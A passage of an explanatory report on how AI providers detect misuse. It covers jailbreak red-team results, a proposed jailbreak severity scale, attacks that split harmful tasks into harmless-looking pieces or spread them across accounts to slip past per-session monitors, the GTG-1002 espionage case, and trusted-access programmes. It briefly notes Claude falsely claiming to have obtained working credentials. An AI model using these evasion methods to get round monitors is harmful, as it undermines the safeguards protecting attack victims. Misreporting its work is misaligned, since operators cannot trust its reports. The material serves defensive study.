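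These findings are compatible, since the four firms' failure suggests that a qualifying jailbreak was hard to find with the access they had, while OpenAI's success shows that some existed when it searched. The system card doesn't report how many attempts the firms made or how many hours they spent. Anthropic published both figures for the test of its probe cascade, so the firms' result is harder to interpret. The firms may also have found isolated prohibited answers that didn't meet the criteria. OpenAI keeps testing its mitigations against new attacks, but fixing the jailbreaks it found doesn't reveal how many others remain.

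### Attacks on the Fable models

Anthropic's launch tests of Claude Fable 5 also used an automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to get the model to carry out offensive cyber tasks and could go back and try again after a block. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, 5.4% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of the tasks as simple and unrepresentative of real cyber operations, and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

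This is a large improvement, but 5.4% is still enough for a persistent attacker to succeed on simple tasks. Complex tasks may be safer because each additional step gives the detectors another chance to catch the attack. They are also harder for the model even when nothing blocks it, so some failures may reflect the limits of its ability.

A public programme that pays bounties for reported jailbreaks produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

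In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested the models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that were revised in response to the model's output. This supports the distinction between fixed and adaptive tests, although the ten categories extend beyond cyber and biological misuse.

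The institute later added Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and changed how it confirmed successes. The first version used a majority vote of three language models, while the later one requires at least four out of five to agree. The stricter rule can lower the success rate even if the models haven't changed, so rates from the two versions may not be directly comparable.

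Company policy can also change the results. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but lets the newer model search for vulnerabilities in more cases. So an answer that would have counted as a successful attack on Fable 5 might be allowed from Fable 5.1.

Anthropic doesn't expect its present methods to be enough against the most capable attackers. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap says the company may have to stop people more sophisticated than those it can currently simulate. It hopes to develop a largely automated method that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme do together. In November 2026 it published a report by Rahn and colleagues on automated red-teaming. Alfano and colleagues compare that work to their own because it can test whether an agent achieves a prohibited goal in a computer environment, not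 just whether a chatbot reveals prohibited information.

### Grading a jailbreak

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Without an agreed standard for what counts as a jailbreak, outsiders can't easily tell whether such a claim concerns a trivial lapse or a serious failure.

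Anthropic has proposed a scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The company developed the draft with industry partners and wants AI developers and governments to use the same terms when they discuss a jailbreak. The level depends on four scores:

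- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works for only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
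- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or has no near-term fix, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

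The company illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that allowed a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

This approach focuses on what an attacker gains, which seems right for setting priorities. But if several companies release models that will all help with the same dangerous task, a jailbreak of any one of them scores as less severe, even as the total danger grows. The discoverability score can also change suddenly if someone publishes the technique, so a company would have to reassess old findings as well as new ones.

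The scale also helps to explain why a finding of "no universal jailbreak" doesn't rule out dangerous narrower ones. The two task-specific jailbreaks from Fable 5's bounty programme would presumably each score low for breadth. Either could still be dangerous if its one task were important enough, which is why the draft allows reviewers to raise the level.

### How little is public about biology

The severity scale and most of the detailed test results cover only cybersecurity. Google's main experiments and all of Reflection AI's are about cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues say that extending their probe to biological weapons would require suitable training data, clear policies and separate tests. The main public exception is Anthropic's red-teaming of its probe cascade, which used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

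OpenAI tested both Astra's biological and cyber safeguards against jailbreaks, but the specific results it describes for the complete system concern exploits. Its fixed biology jailbreak tests cover only the model's refusals. SecureBio tested the safeguarded system on a set of biology prompts, without a determined attacker.

Secrecy partly explains this. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It has shown them to selected outside experts for feedback but keeps them from the public because the details could be dangerous. Publishing a full account of which biological questions got past a detector would create a similar risk.

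Biological results are also harder to score than cyber results. A computer can check whether an exploit works on its target, but nobody can safely test whether an answer would help someone build a biological weapon, so experts have to judge how useful and accurate the answer is. A simple refusal rate also leaves out differences in risk among the answers that don't count as refusals, and SecureBio noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that these differences can be substantial.

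No published test comparable to Iris's measures how well a biology probe finds the harmful parts of a scientist's long session with an AI agent, and it would be risky to estimate this from cyber results. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes cyber misuse as the more difficult domain for probes, so biology detectors might be more accurate than Google's or Reflection AI's results suggest. But the keyword problem is especially severe in biology, and probes trained on small open-weight models still had trouble with long technical discussions in that field.

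## Why behaviour over time shows what a single prompt does not

A classifier can only assess the conversation it receives, and a long harmful project may leave little evidence in any one conversation. Providers therefore also look at what an actor does over days or months. This record can reveal a plan that no single request would, but the classifier's mistakes also accumulate in it.

### Permissible steps that add up to an attack

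In its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI notes that steps it would allow one at a time can add up to something harmful, even when the user spreads them over several sessions, accounts or tools. It therefore assesses cyber risk by operation and campaign. For each catastrophic scenario, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs to find vulnerabilities, develop reliable exploits, chain the steps together and sustain an intrusion. OpenAI also expects a biological attacker to need repeated troubleshooting, which poses the same problem because each request could look like a student's or a technician's.

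*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let h be a harmful goal and c_i the content of message i, and read ⊨ as "amounts to". There are then two kinds of misuse:

direct harm: c_i ⊨ h for some single message i

decomposition: {c_i, c_j, …} ⊨ h for some group of messages, although each looks harmless alone

A monitor that scores messages one by one can find only the first kind. Checking every group of messages isn't practical, since 200 messages contain 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. No one can list all the harmful goals in advance, either.

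The benchmark's analysis found that an AI agent working through a divided task typically takes a step that is harmful in itself, such as accessing credentials, several requests before it completes the plan. A monitor may therefore be able to intervene early. This probably helps less in biology, where most of the harmful actions happen in a laboratory that the provider can't observe.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker gains by dividing a task. It uses 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model broke each question into several harmless-looking ones for GPT-5 and combined the answers, it got 50.6% right. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. Against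 models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks often did as well or better, so dividing the task seems to help most against the best-defended models. The questions were multiple-choice, and answering them is much easier than building a weapon.

The same study suggests why a probe might miss these requests. The researchers mapped the activations of a small open-weight model, Llama 3, as it read different prompts. Jailbreak prompts lay close to questions that models refuse, while the divided requests lay mostly among harmless biology questions. Pieces looked more harmless when a question was split into more of them. The map greatly simplifies the activations, but it is consistent with the researchers' finding that divided requests are much harder to classify one at a time.

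The weakness also appears in real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who built surveillance malware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

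### What each unit of observation adds

How much of a pattern a provider can see depends on what it groups together.

| Unit | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A request or answer that is harmful by itself | Lacks context |
| Conversation | How a task develops, and what the user does after a refusal | Leaves out earlier and later sessions |
| Account | Repetition, escalation and the range of topics over weeks | Several people may share one account, or one person may use several |
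| End user of a customer's application | Which of the customer's users is behind a request | Relies on the customer to tell its users apart |
| Organisation | Related work by colleagues, and its likely purpose | Most members may be doing ordinary work |

Repetition and escalation are the simplest patterns. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests that a model has already refused, which can indicate that someone is refining a jailbreak. It also recommends tracking rapid changes in intent, such as from general questions to running code or accessing sensitive data. Both patterns can be innocent. A scientist whose request is mistakenly refused will probably rephrase it several times, and students normally progress from general questions to technical ones.

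The range of an account's requests can settle some of these cases. A network administrator might well ask how to scan a network or export a database. But if the same account asks for help doing both at several unrelated companies, and then asks what stolen customer records sell for, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe.

Anthropic looked for patterns of this kind in 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how an actor organises an operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. It then extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour revealed by the analysis, so each safeguard informs the other. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, and actors who avoid detection may behave differently.

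An account can also look different once it is linked to others. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russia-based group that used Claude to develop software for armed drones. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the group, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. The opposite problem arises when many people use one account. The report also describes a reseller's account, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. A sudden change of topic in such an account might mean only that a different customer was using it.

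Grouping more activity together gives reviewers more context but also more innocent use to sort through. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

### Identifying the end user behind an application

Many people use a model through another company's product. Suppose a study app has 50,000 users and sends all their questions to OpenAI from one API account. If one user spends weeks asking for dangerous help, those requests are mixed in with everyone else's. OpenAI could act against the whole app, which would punish the other 49,999 users, or wait for clearer evidence.

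OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a label that the customer attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells customers to create the label by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that is always the same for the same input but doesn't directly reveal it. This lets OpenAI connect one user's requests over time without receiving the person's name. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session ID instead, though this presumably links only the requests in one visit.

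According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the identifier lets OpenAI block one end user instead of the whole organisation and give the customer more specific feedback about violations. The identifier has to stay the same for each user to be useful, but it does not carry over automatically between APIs or sessions. For example, a customer that adds live voice conversations to a text product must send the same identifier again for each voice session.

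The identifier is optional, and its usefulness depends on how the customer assigns it. OpenAI can't see a user's history if the application gives them a new identifier for every request, and it can't tell users apart if they all share one. A blocked user can also get a new identifier by opening another account with the application, so OpenAI asks customers to prevent this.

Some requests are hard to link even to others in the same conversation. OpenAI says that certain API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor for agents acting against their users' intentions cannot use them to reconstruct everything an agent did. A misuse monitor that relied on the same information would have the same problem.

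### Why counting flags works for some users and fails for others

The simplest way to use an account's history is to count its flags. The example below uses invented numbers and does not describe any company's method.

Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.5% per conversation, and an innocent account has 200 conversations. If the false flags are independent, the chance of at least one is

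1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

A provider that acted on the first flag would therefore act against most of its busy innocent users. The chance of k flags is

C(200, k) × 0.005^k × 0.995^(200−k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of 200. Adding up the chances for 0 to 4 flags and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of five or more, which is about 0.4%.

The same rule would catch most persistent attackers, even with a mediocre detector. If an account has 20 harmful conversations and the detector flags each with a probability of 50%, the chance of five or more flags is over 99%. This is the best argument for judging accounts, because a detector too unreliable to classify one conversation can still be informative about a long series. But each harmful conversation must have a fair chance of being flagged, which may not be true when an attacker splits a task into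 parts that look harmless.

The 0.4% figure is also too optimistic for some innocent users, because it is based on the assumption that every conversation is equally likely to cause a false alarm. A penetration tester asks about exploits every day. If one of these conversations causes a false alarm, similar ones probably will too, for the same reason, so ten flags may be little more informative than one.

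Suppose 10% of innocent accounts belong to security professionals whose conversations the detector wrongly flags 5% of the time, and that it never flags the other 90%. The average false-positive rate is still 0.5%. But a security professional with 200 conversations has a 97% chance of five or more flags. Nearly 10% of all innocent accounts would therefore reach five flags, compared with 0.4% if every account had the same 0.5% rate.

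Requiring more flags doesn't separate attackers from security professionals. With a minimum of ten, the rule catches about 59% of the attackers in this example and 55% of the security professionals, because the two groups produce similar numbers of flags. A provider needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as who owns the systems under test.

OpenAI offers trusted access as a remedy for such mistakes. It has also given its monitors more context for accounts it already considers high-risk, so that they can catch this kind of cyber abuse. More context could also help an innocent tester if it includes evidence that the work is legitimate.

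### Summarising a user's history

A count of flagged conversations leaves out most of what happened in them. A reviewer could learn more by reading the account's whole history, but an active account may produce far more text than a person has time to read or a language model can process at once.

Anthropic published one solution in February 2025, after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, illustrates the need for it with a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The individual clicks look the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

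The system first has a language model summarise each interaction, including what the user seems to want and what actually happened. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and its summary only a few hundred. The system then collects hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and has a model write a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is useful because the model may have cited only the interactions that support its conclusion.

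Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. The reports on whole users are harder to score. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable in practice but give no error rate, so the figures don't show how often the system misses a harmful user. If an attacker divided a task well, the summaries might also contain nothing suspicious, and the user reports are based only on those summaries.

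The model has instructions to report serious harms even if they aren't on its list of known harms. In one case, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. Apart from known testers' activity, the worst behaviour the system had found by then was a limited amount of advertising spam. The researchers were already adapting the method for cyber misuse and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

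*Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking the capabilities each user accumulates across sessions and ignoring what users say they intend. It argues that a piece of code or advice may not be recognisably harmful when the model produces it, because its significance depends on what the same user obtains later. This approach seems well suited to cybersecurity, where users can easily lie about the purpose of their work. But a legitimate tester would accumulate many of the same capabilities as an attacker. The method also assumes that an attacker does everything under one user ID.

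### Comparing accounts with one another

That last assumption is a serious limitation, because an attacker can open more accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system that spreads a hacking exercise over several accounts, then built a monitor to catch it. On a set of difficult exercises, the model directing the attack solved none alone, but it solved 37% to 40% when other agents did parts of the work without knowing the goal. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that saw only one agent's session at a time caught about 20% of these attacks. The same monitor caught nearly all attacks that were divided up within a single session.

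The new monitor is called stateful because it remembers earlier traffic. It processes each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts them into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The system finds the closest existing cluster of earlier sessions by multiplying the new embedding with the average embedding of each cluster, number by number, and adding up the products. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.
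4. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious sessions, a language model reads the related sessions together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

The system decides whether a cluster has enough evidence by adding up the cluster's highest suspicion scores. In an invented example, five sessions that each score 0.45 would all stay below a single-session threshold of 0.8, but their total of 2.25 would exceed a cluster limit of 2. Comparing a request with a few clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

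The researchers hid the attacks in harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
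| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor made fewer than half as many mistakes at the same level of detection. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In a two-month exercise, red-teamers who knew how it worked helped the researchers improve it. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

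But a provider could not use this monitor to block answers at these settings. Refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations would be 43,000 mistakes per million, while Anthropic's probe cascade refused about 500 exchanges per million in total. The two tests used different traffic and different rules, but those differences are far too small to explain an 86-fold gap. Real misuse is also much rarer than one in a hundred, and the researchers found that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. In its present form, the method might be more useful for choosing groups of accounts to investigate.

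Clustering can also group innocent people together. Students working on the same security exercise would send similar requests from separate accounts, as a coordinated group of attackers might.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of AI misuse that emerged from a long pattern of activity. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and identifies it as Chinese and state-sponsored.

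People chose the targets. The group's software then divided each attack into technical tasks for several instances of Claude, which searched for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and analysed data. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms and to be doing defensive testing. The software kept track of the whole attack, so each instance of Claude could do its tasks without the full plan.

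Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic cites this pace as evidence that the model was working autonomously. A single request would not have revealed the pace or the similar work going on against many organisations at once.

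The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Anthropic doesn't say which signal came first or how long the campaign had been running. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate distributed ones.

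By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, Claude had searched databases and extracted proprietary information. There was also evidence that the operators had passed continuing access to other teams, which closing an account would not undo. But Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

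The case supports judging actors by their behaviour over time, but it also shows that the evidence can arrive late. Later attacks may leave even less time. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals using AI who went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A review that takes days would not have helped that victim, though it can still reduce the harm to later ones.

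### From one blocked request to a research platform

In a case that began in May 2026, a biological classifier blocked a single request for Claude's help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The proposed work would have made the virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such research can contribute to vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The application presented the work as civilian but placed it at a military research institute.

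The classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, so a system that judged each answer on its own would have taken no further action. The combination of subject and institution led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military affiliations, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its users' locations, and its developers were building a way to reroute requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

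Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The investigation added information about who was doing the work and how they were getting access, only part of which was in the text of the blocked request.

A second case from the same month fits the expectation that biological work requires persistent help. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited, mostly clerical help.

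The reseller account with more than a dozen customers is a counterexample. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. An hour's work by one customer leaves little behaviour to analyse. The account's registration and logins were clearer warning signs. Someone had registered it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and its operators logged in through proxies (intermediary servers) shared with a network of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

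## What happens to a flagged account, and how verified users get more access

OpenAI has published an outline of how it responds to accounts its monitors flag. Most steps are less severe than a ban, because many flagged users do legitimate work. Trusted access programmes exist mainly for those users, and the strongest cyber models are now available only through these programmes.

### From a risk threshold to a penalty

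According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, an account that reaches a risk threshold for cybersecurity or for biology and chemistry may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI can penalise openly malicious activity, as well as dual-use work that shows signs of malicious intent or escalates towards harm. Such dual-use work could include repeated attempts to chain exploits, or repeated requests for practical help in biology that the company's policy rules out.

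After the review, OpenAI may do one or more of the following:

- monitor the account more closely
- move it to a configuration that blocks more
- prompt the user to apply for trusted access
- withdraw the most advanced cyber or biology capabilities
- suspend or ban the account, in the more worrying cases

The choice depends on the product and the circumstances. OpenAI doesn't promise to try the milder steps first.

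OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for cyber users lists several possible signs of a flagged account: a notice that access is temporarily limited, a switch to a weaker fallback model, an error code or an ordinary refusal. A single risky-looking request can also produce these, so a user can't easily tell whether the request or the account's history was the cause.

A simple calculation shows why a provider would want milder options than a ban. Let p be the probability that an account is malicious, H the harm it would do if left alone, e the share of that harm that an action prevents, and C the cost of the action to an innocent user. Then

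expected loss = p × H × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × C

Suppose H is 1,000 and the provider has three options, with these invented values:

| Action | Share of harm prevented (e) | Cost to an innocent user (C) | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 0.7% |
| Refuse more requests | 0.7 | 5 | Between 0.7% and 28% |
| Ban the account | 0.95 | 100 | Above 28% |

Without the middle option of extra refusals, the provider would have to either ignore weak evidence or ban people because of it. But because this penalty is mild, it also makes sense on very weak evidence. At the lower end of the middle range, more than 99% of the accounts that face extra refusals belong to innocent users.

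### Stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts

OpenAI trained Astra to follow a second, more cautious policy, which the company switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. In cybersecurity, this policy rules out most of the dual-use help that Astra normally gives.

Astra has a similar setting for biology, which makes it respond cautiously to a wider range of dual-use prompts. With this setting on, 97.7% of its responses in OpenAI's test were safe. OpenAI gives no matching figure for harmless requests, so it is unknown how much the setting hinders a scientist who is wrongly assessed as high-risk.

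With this adjustable refusal boundary, the model can decline the dangerous part of a task and help with the rest, while a stricter classifier usually has to stop the whole answer. The user also keeps the account, and OpenAI can presumably reverse the setting if a later review clears them. But the setting relies on the model's own refusals, and a jailbreak that defeats those might also defeat the stricter version, so the separate monitors remain important.

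A stricter setting is also harder to notice than a ban. A banned attacker knows to open another account, but one who gets more refusals may just think the model is cautious. An innocent user may assume the same and never realise there is a decision to contest. OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions of the setting whether it notifies the people affected.

### Appeals and published figures

The system card gives no numerical thresholds for enforcement. It also leaves out how many accounts reach each step, how often a person reviews the evidence, how long restrictions last and how to appeal. Keeping the thresholds secret is reasonable, since attackers could use them to stay just below the limit. That reason is much weaker for the number of accounts restricted or the share of decisions reversed.

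Anthropic publishes more about the accounts it bans. It has released case reports and an analysis of banned cyber accounts, and its Transparency Hub gives half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. These totals cover all kinds of violation, so they can't show how often security researchers or biologists win appeals. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has described how state-backed and criminal groups used Gemini, and says Google disables such groups' accounts and projects. Case reports like these are useful evidence about attackers but contain little about people whom a company restricted by mistake.

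If a safeguard blocks a clearly defensive request, OpenAI's trusted cyber users can send Support the error message, the request ID and a short description of the task. Support cannot overturn a failed identity verification or explain the checks behind it.

### Trusted access as a reply to the main objection

OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is a coarse tool for dual-use work and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive uses. A penetration tester who loses access to advanced cyber capabilities because of one suspicious project also loses it for every other client's work. By August 2026, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

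OpenAI's response is to verify who its users are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also released a model that refused defensive work less often and could analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

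The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and advanced vulnerability research, all with the permission of the system's owner. OpenAI's guide to the programme, as it stood in late November 2026, lists what each tier unlocks:

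| Models | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
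| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI says it still monitors users who get fewer refusals. Axios describes the original Blue tier as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, but OpenAI says some blocks remain even for Red users. A monitor can record a conversation for later review without interrupting it, so trusted users may still build up a history that counts against them.

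Anthropic has been more cautious with its strongest public models. Although it exempted some vetted customers from its weapons classifiers in 2025, it blocks high-risk dual-use cyber work on Claude Fable 5. This policy hinders defenders more but relies less on vetting.

### How OpenAI checks cyber users

OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message, and have at least one physical security key. The key stores a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief can't copy it as they could a password. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager isn't enough. Existing individual members had until October 1, 2026, to comply.

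The identity check links the account to a real person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. The security key makes it harder for anyone else to take over the account. Neither check shows that the person intends to use the model lawfully.

The extra security can also make it harder for honest users to keep their access. Someone who loses a key and all their other sign-in methods has to use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account permanently. A member whose security setup no longer qualifies can lose trusted access, and correcting the problem doesn't automatically restore it.

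OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organisations. They fill in a form about their work and complete a "Know Your Business" check, which verifies the company rather than an individual. OpenAI then does its own checks and decides which tier the organisation can use. Organisations in the Red tier must also enforce single sign-on, so employees log in through a system their employer controls.

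Approval takes effect only once an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then turn it on too. This limits how many employees get extra access and keeps routine work under the standard safeguards.

Members may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but the published requirements don't include proof of permission for each target. OpenAI asks about the applicant's identity, organisation and intended work, then relies largely on the member to follow the rules. Trusted access therefore gives OpenAI much better evidence about who is asking, but only indirect evidence about whether a particular test is authorised.

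### What changed in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tested whether Daybreak Blue allows useful defensive work, and published these completion rates:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary safeguards | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

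With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Blue. OpenAI considers this consistent with its aim of allowing authorised defensive work and blocking other activity. The figure suggests that Blue is still heavily restricted. It doesn't show that the other requests were harmful, because OpenAI reserves some legitimate offensive testing for Red, and requests that get only partial help don't count as completed.

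Most Blue members don't yet get these results from Astra. Before releasing the model, OpenAI said a small group of testers would get access for advanced cyber work first, followed by Blue members. In late November, Blue members outside Red-approved organisations who wanted fewer refusals still had to switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rates one level below Astra in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it is working to extend the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, the jump from 2.4% to 92% is better evidence of what trusted access could offer than of what the typical verified defender has.

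### Biology depends on institutions

OpenAI's biology programme admits organisations and has no individual route like the one into Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and the applicant must show that they have the authority to apply on its behalf. Once admitted, the organisation may use the programme only for the work described in its application.

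The terms pay particular attention to insiders. They call for:

- misconduct policies and ways to report concerns, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who oversees use of the programme and responds to insider threats

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

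These rules assign some of the monitoring to people who know the work. A laboratory's safety officer can find out why a colleague is asking about a toxin, while OpenAI sees mainly the questions. But the officer may be reluctant to report a respected colleague, and a small laboratory may have nobody independent enough for the role.

Members get access to higher-risk biological answers from OpenAI's general models. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI describes in *Request access* as its most capable model for life-sciences research. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 for selected enterprise customers, and reserves it for organisations that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health and have strong security and governance.

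An earlier biology scheme was also limited to selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some beneficial research. The Astra system card doesn't report how much the current programme reduces that friction. It has no biology results comparable to those for Daybreak Blue, so outsiders can't tell how much more a verified virologist can do than an unverified one.

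Requiring an institutional affiliation may exclude fewer people in biology than in cybersecurity, because most experimental biology needs a laboratory, but it still excludes independent computational biologists. Affiliation also doesn't guarantee legitimate use, as Anthropic's investigations of scientists with real affiliations show.

### What one attacker could gain from trusted access

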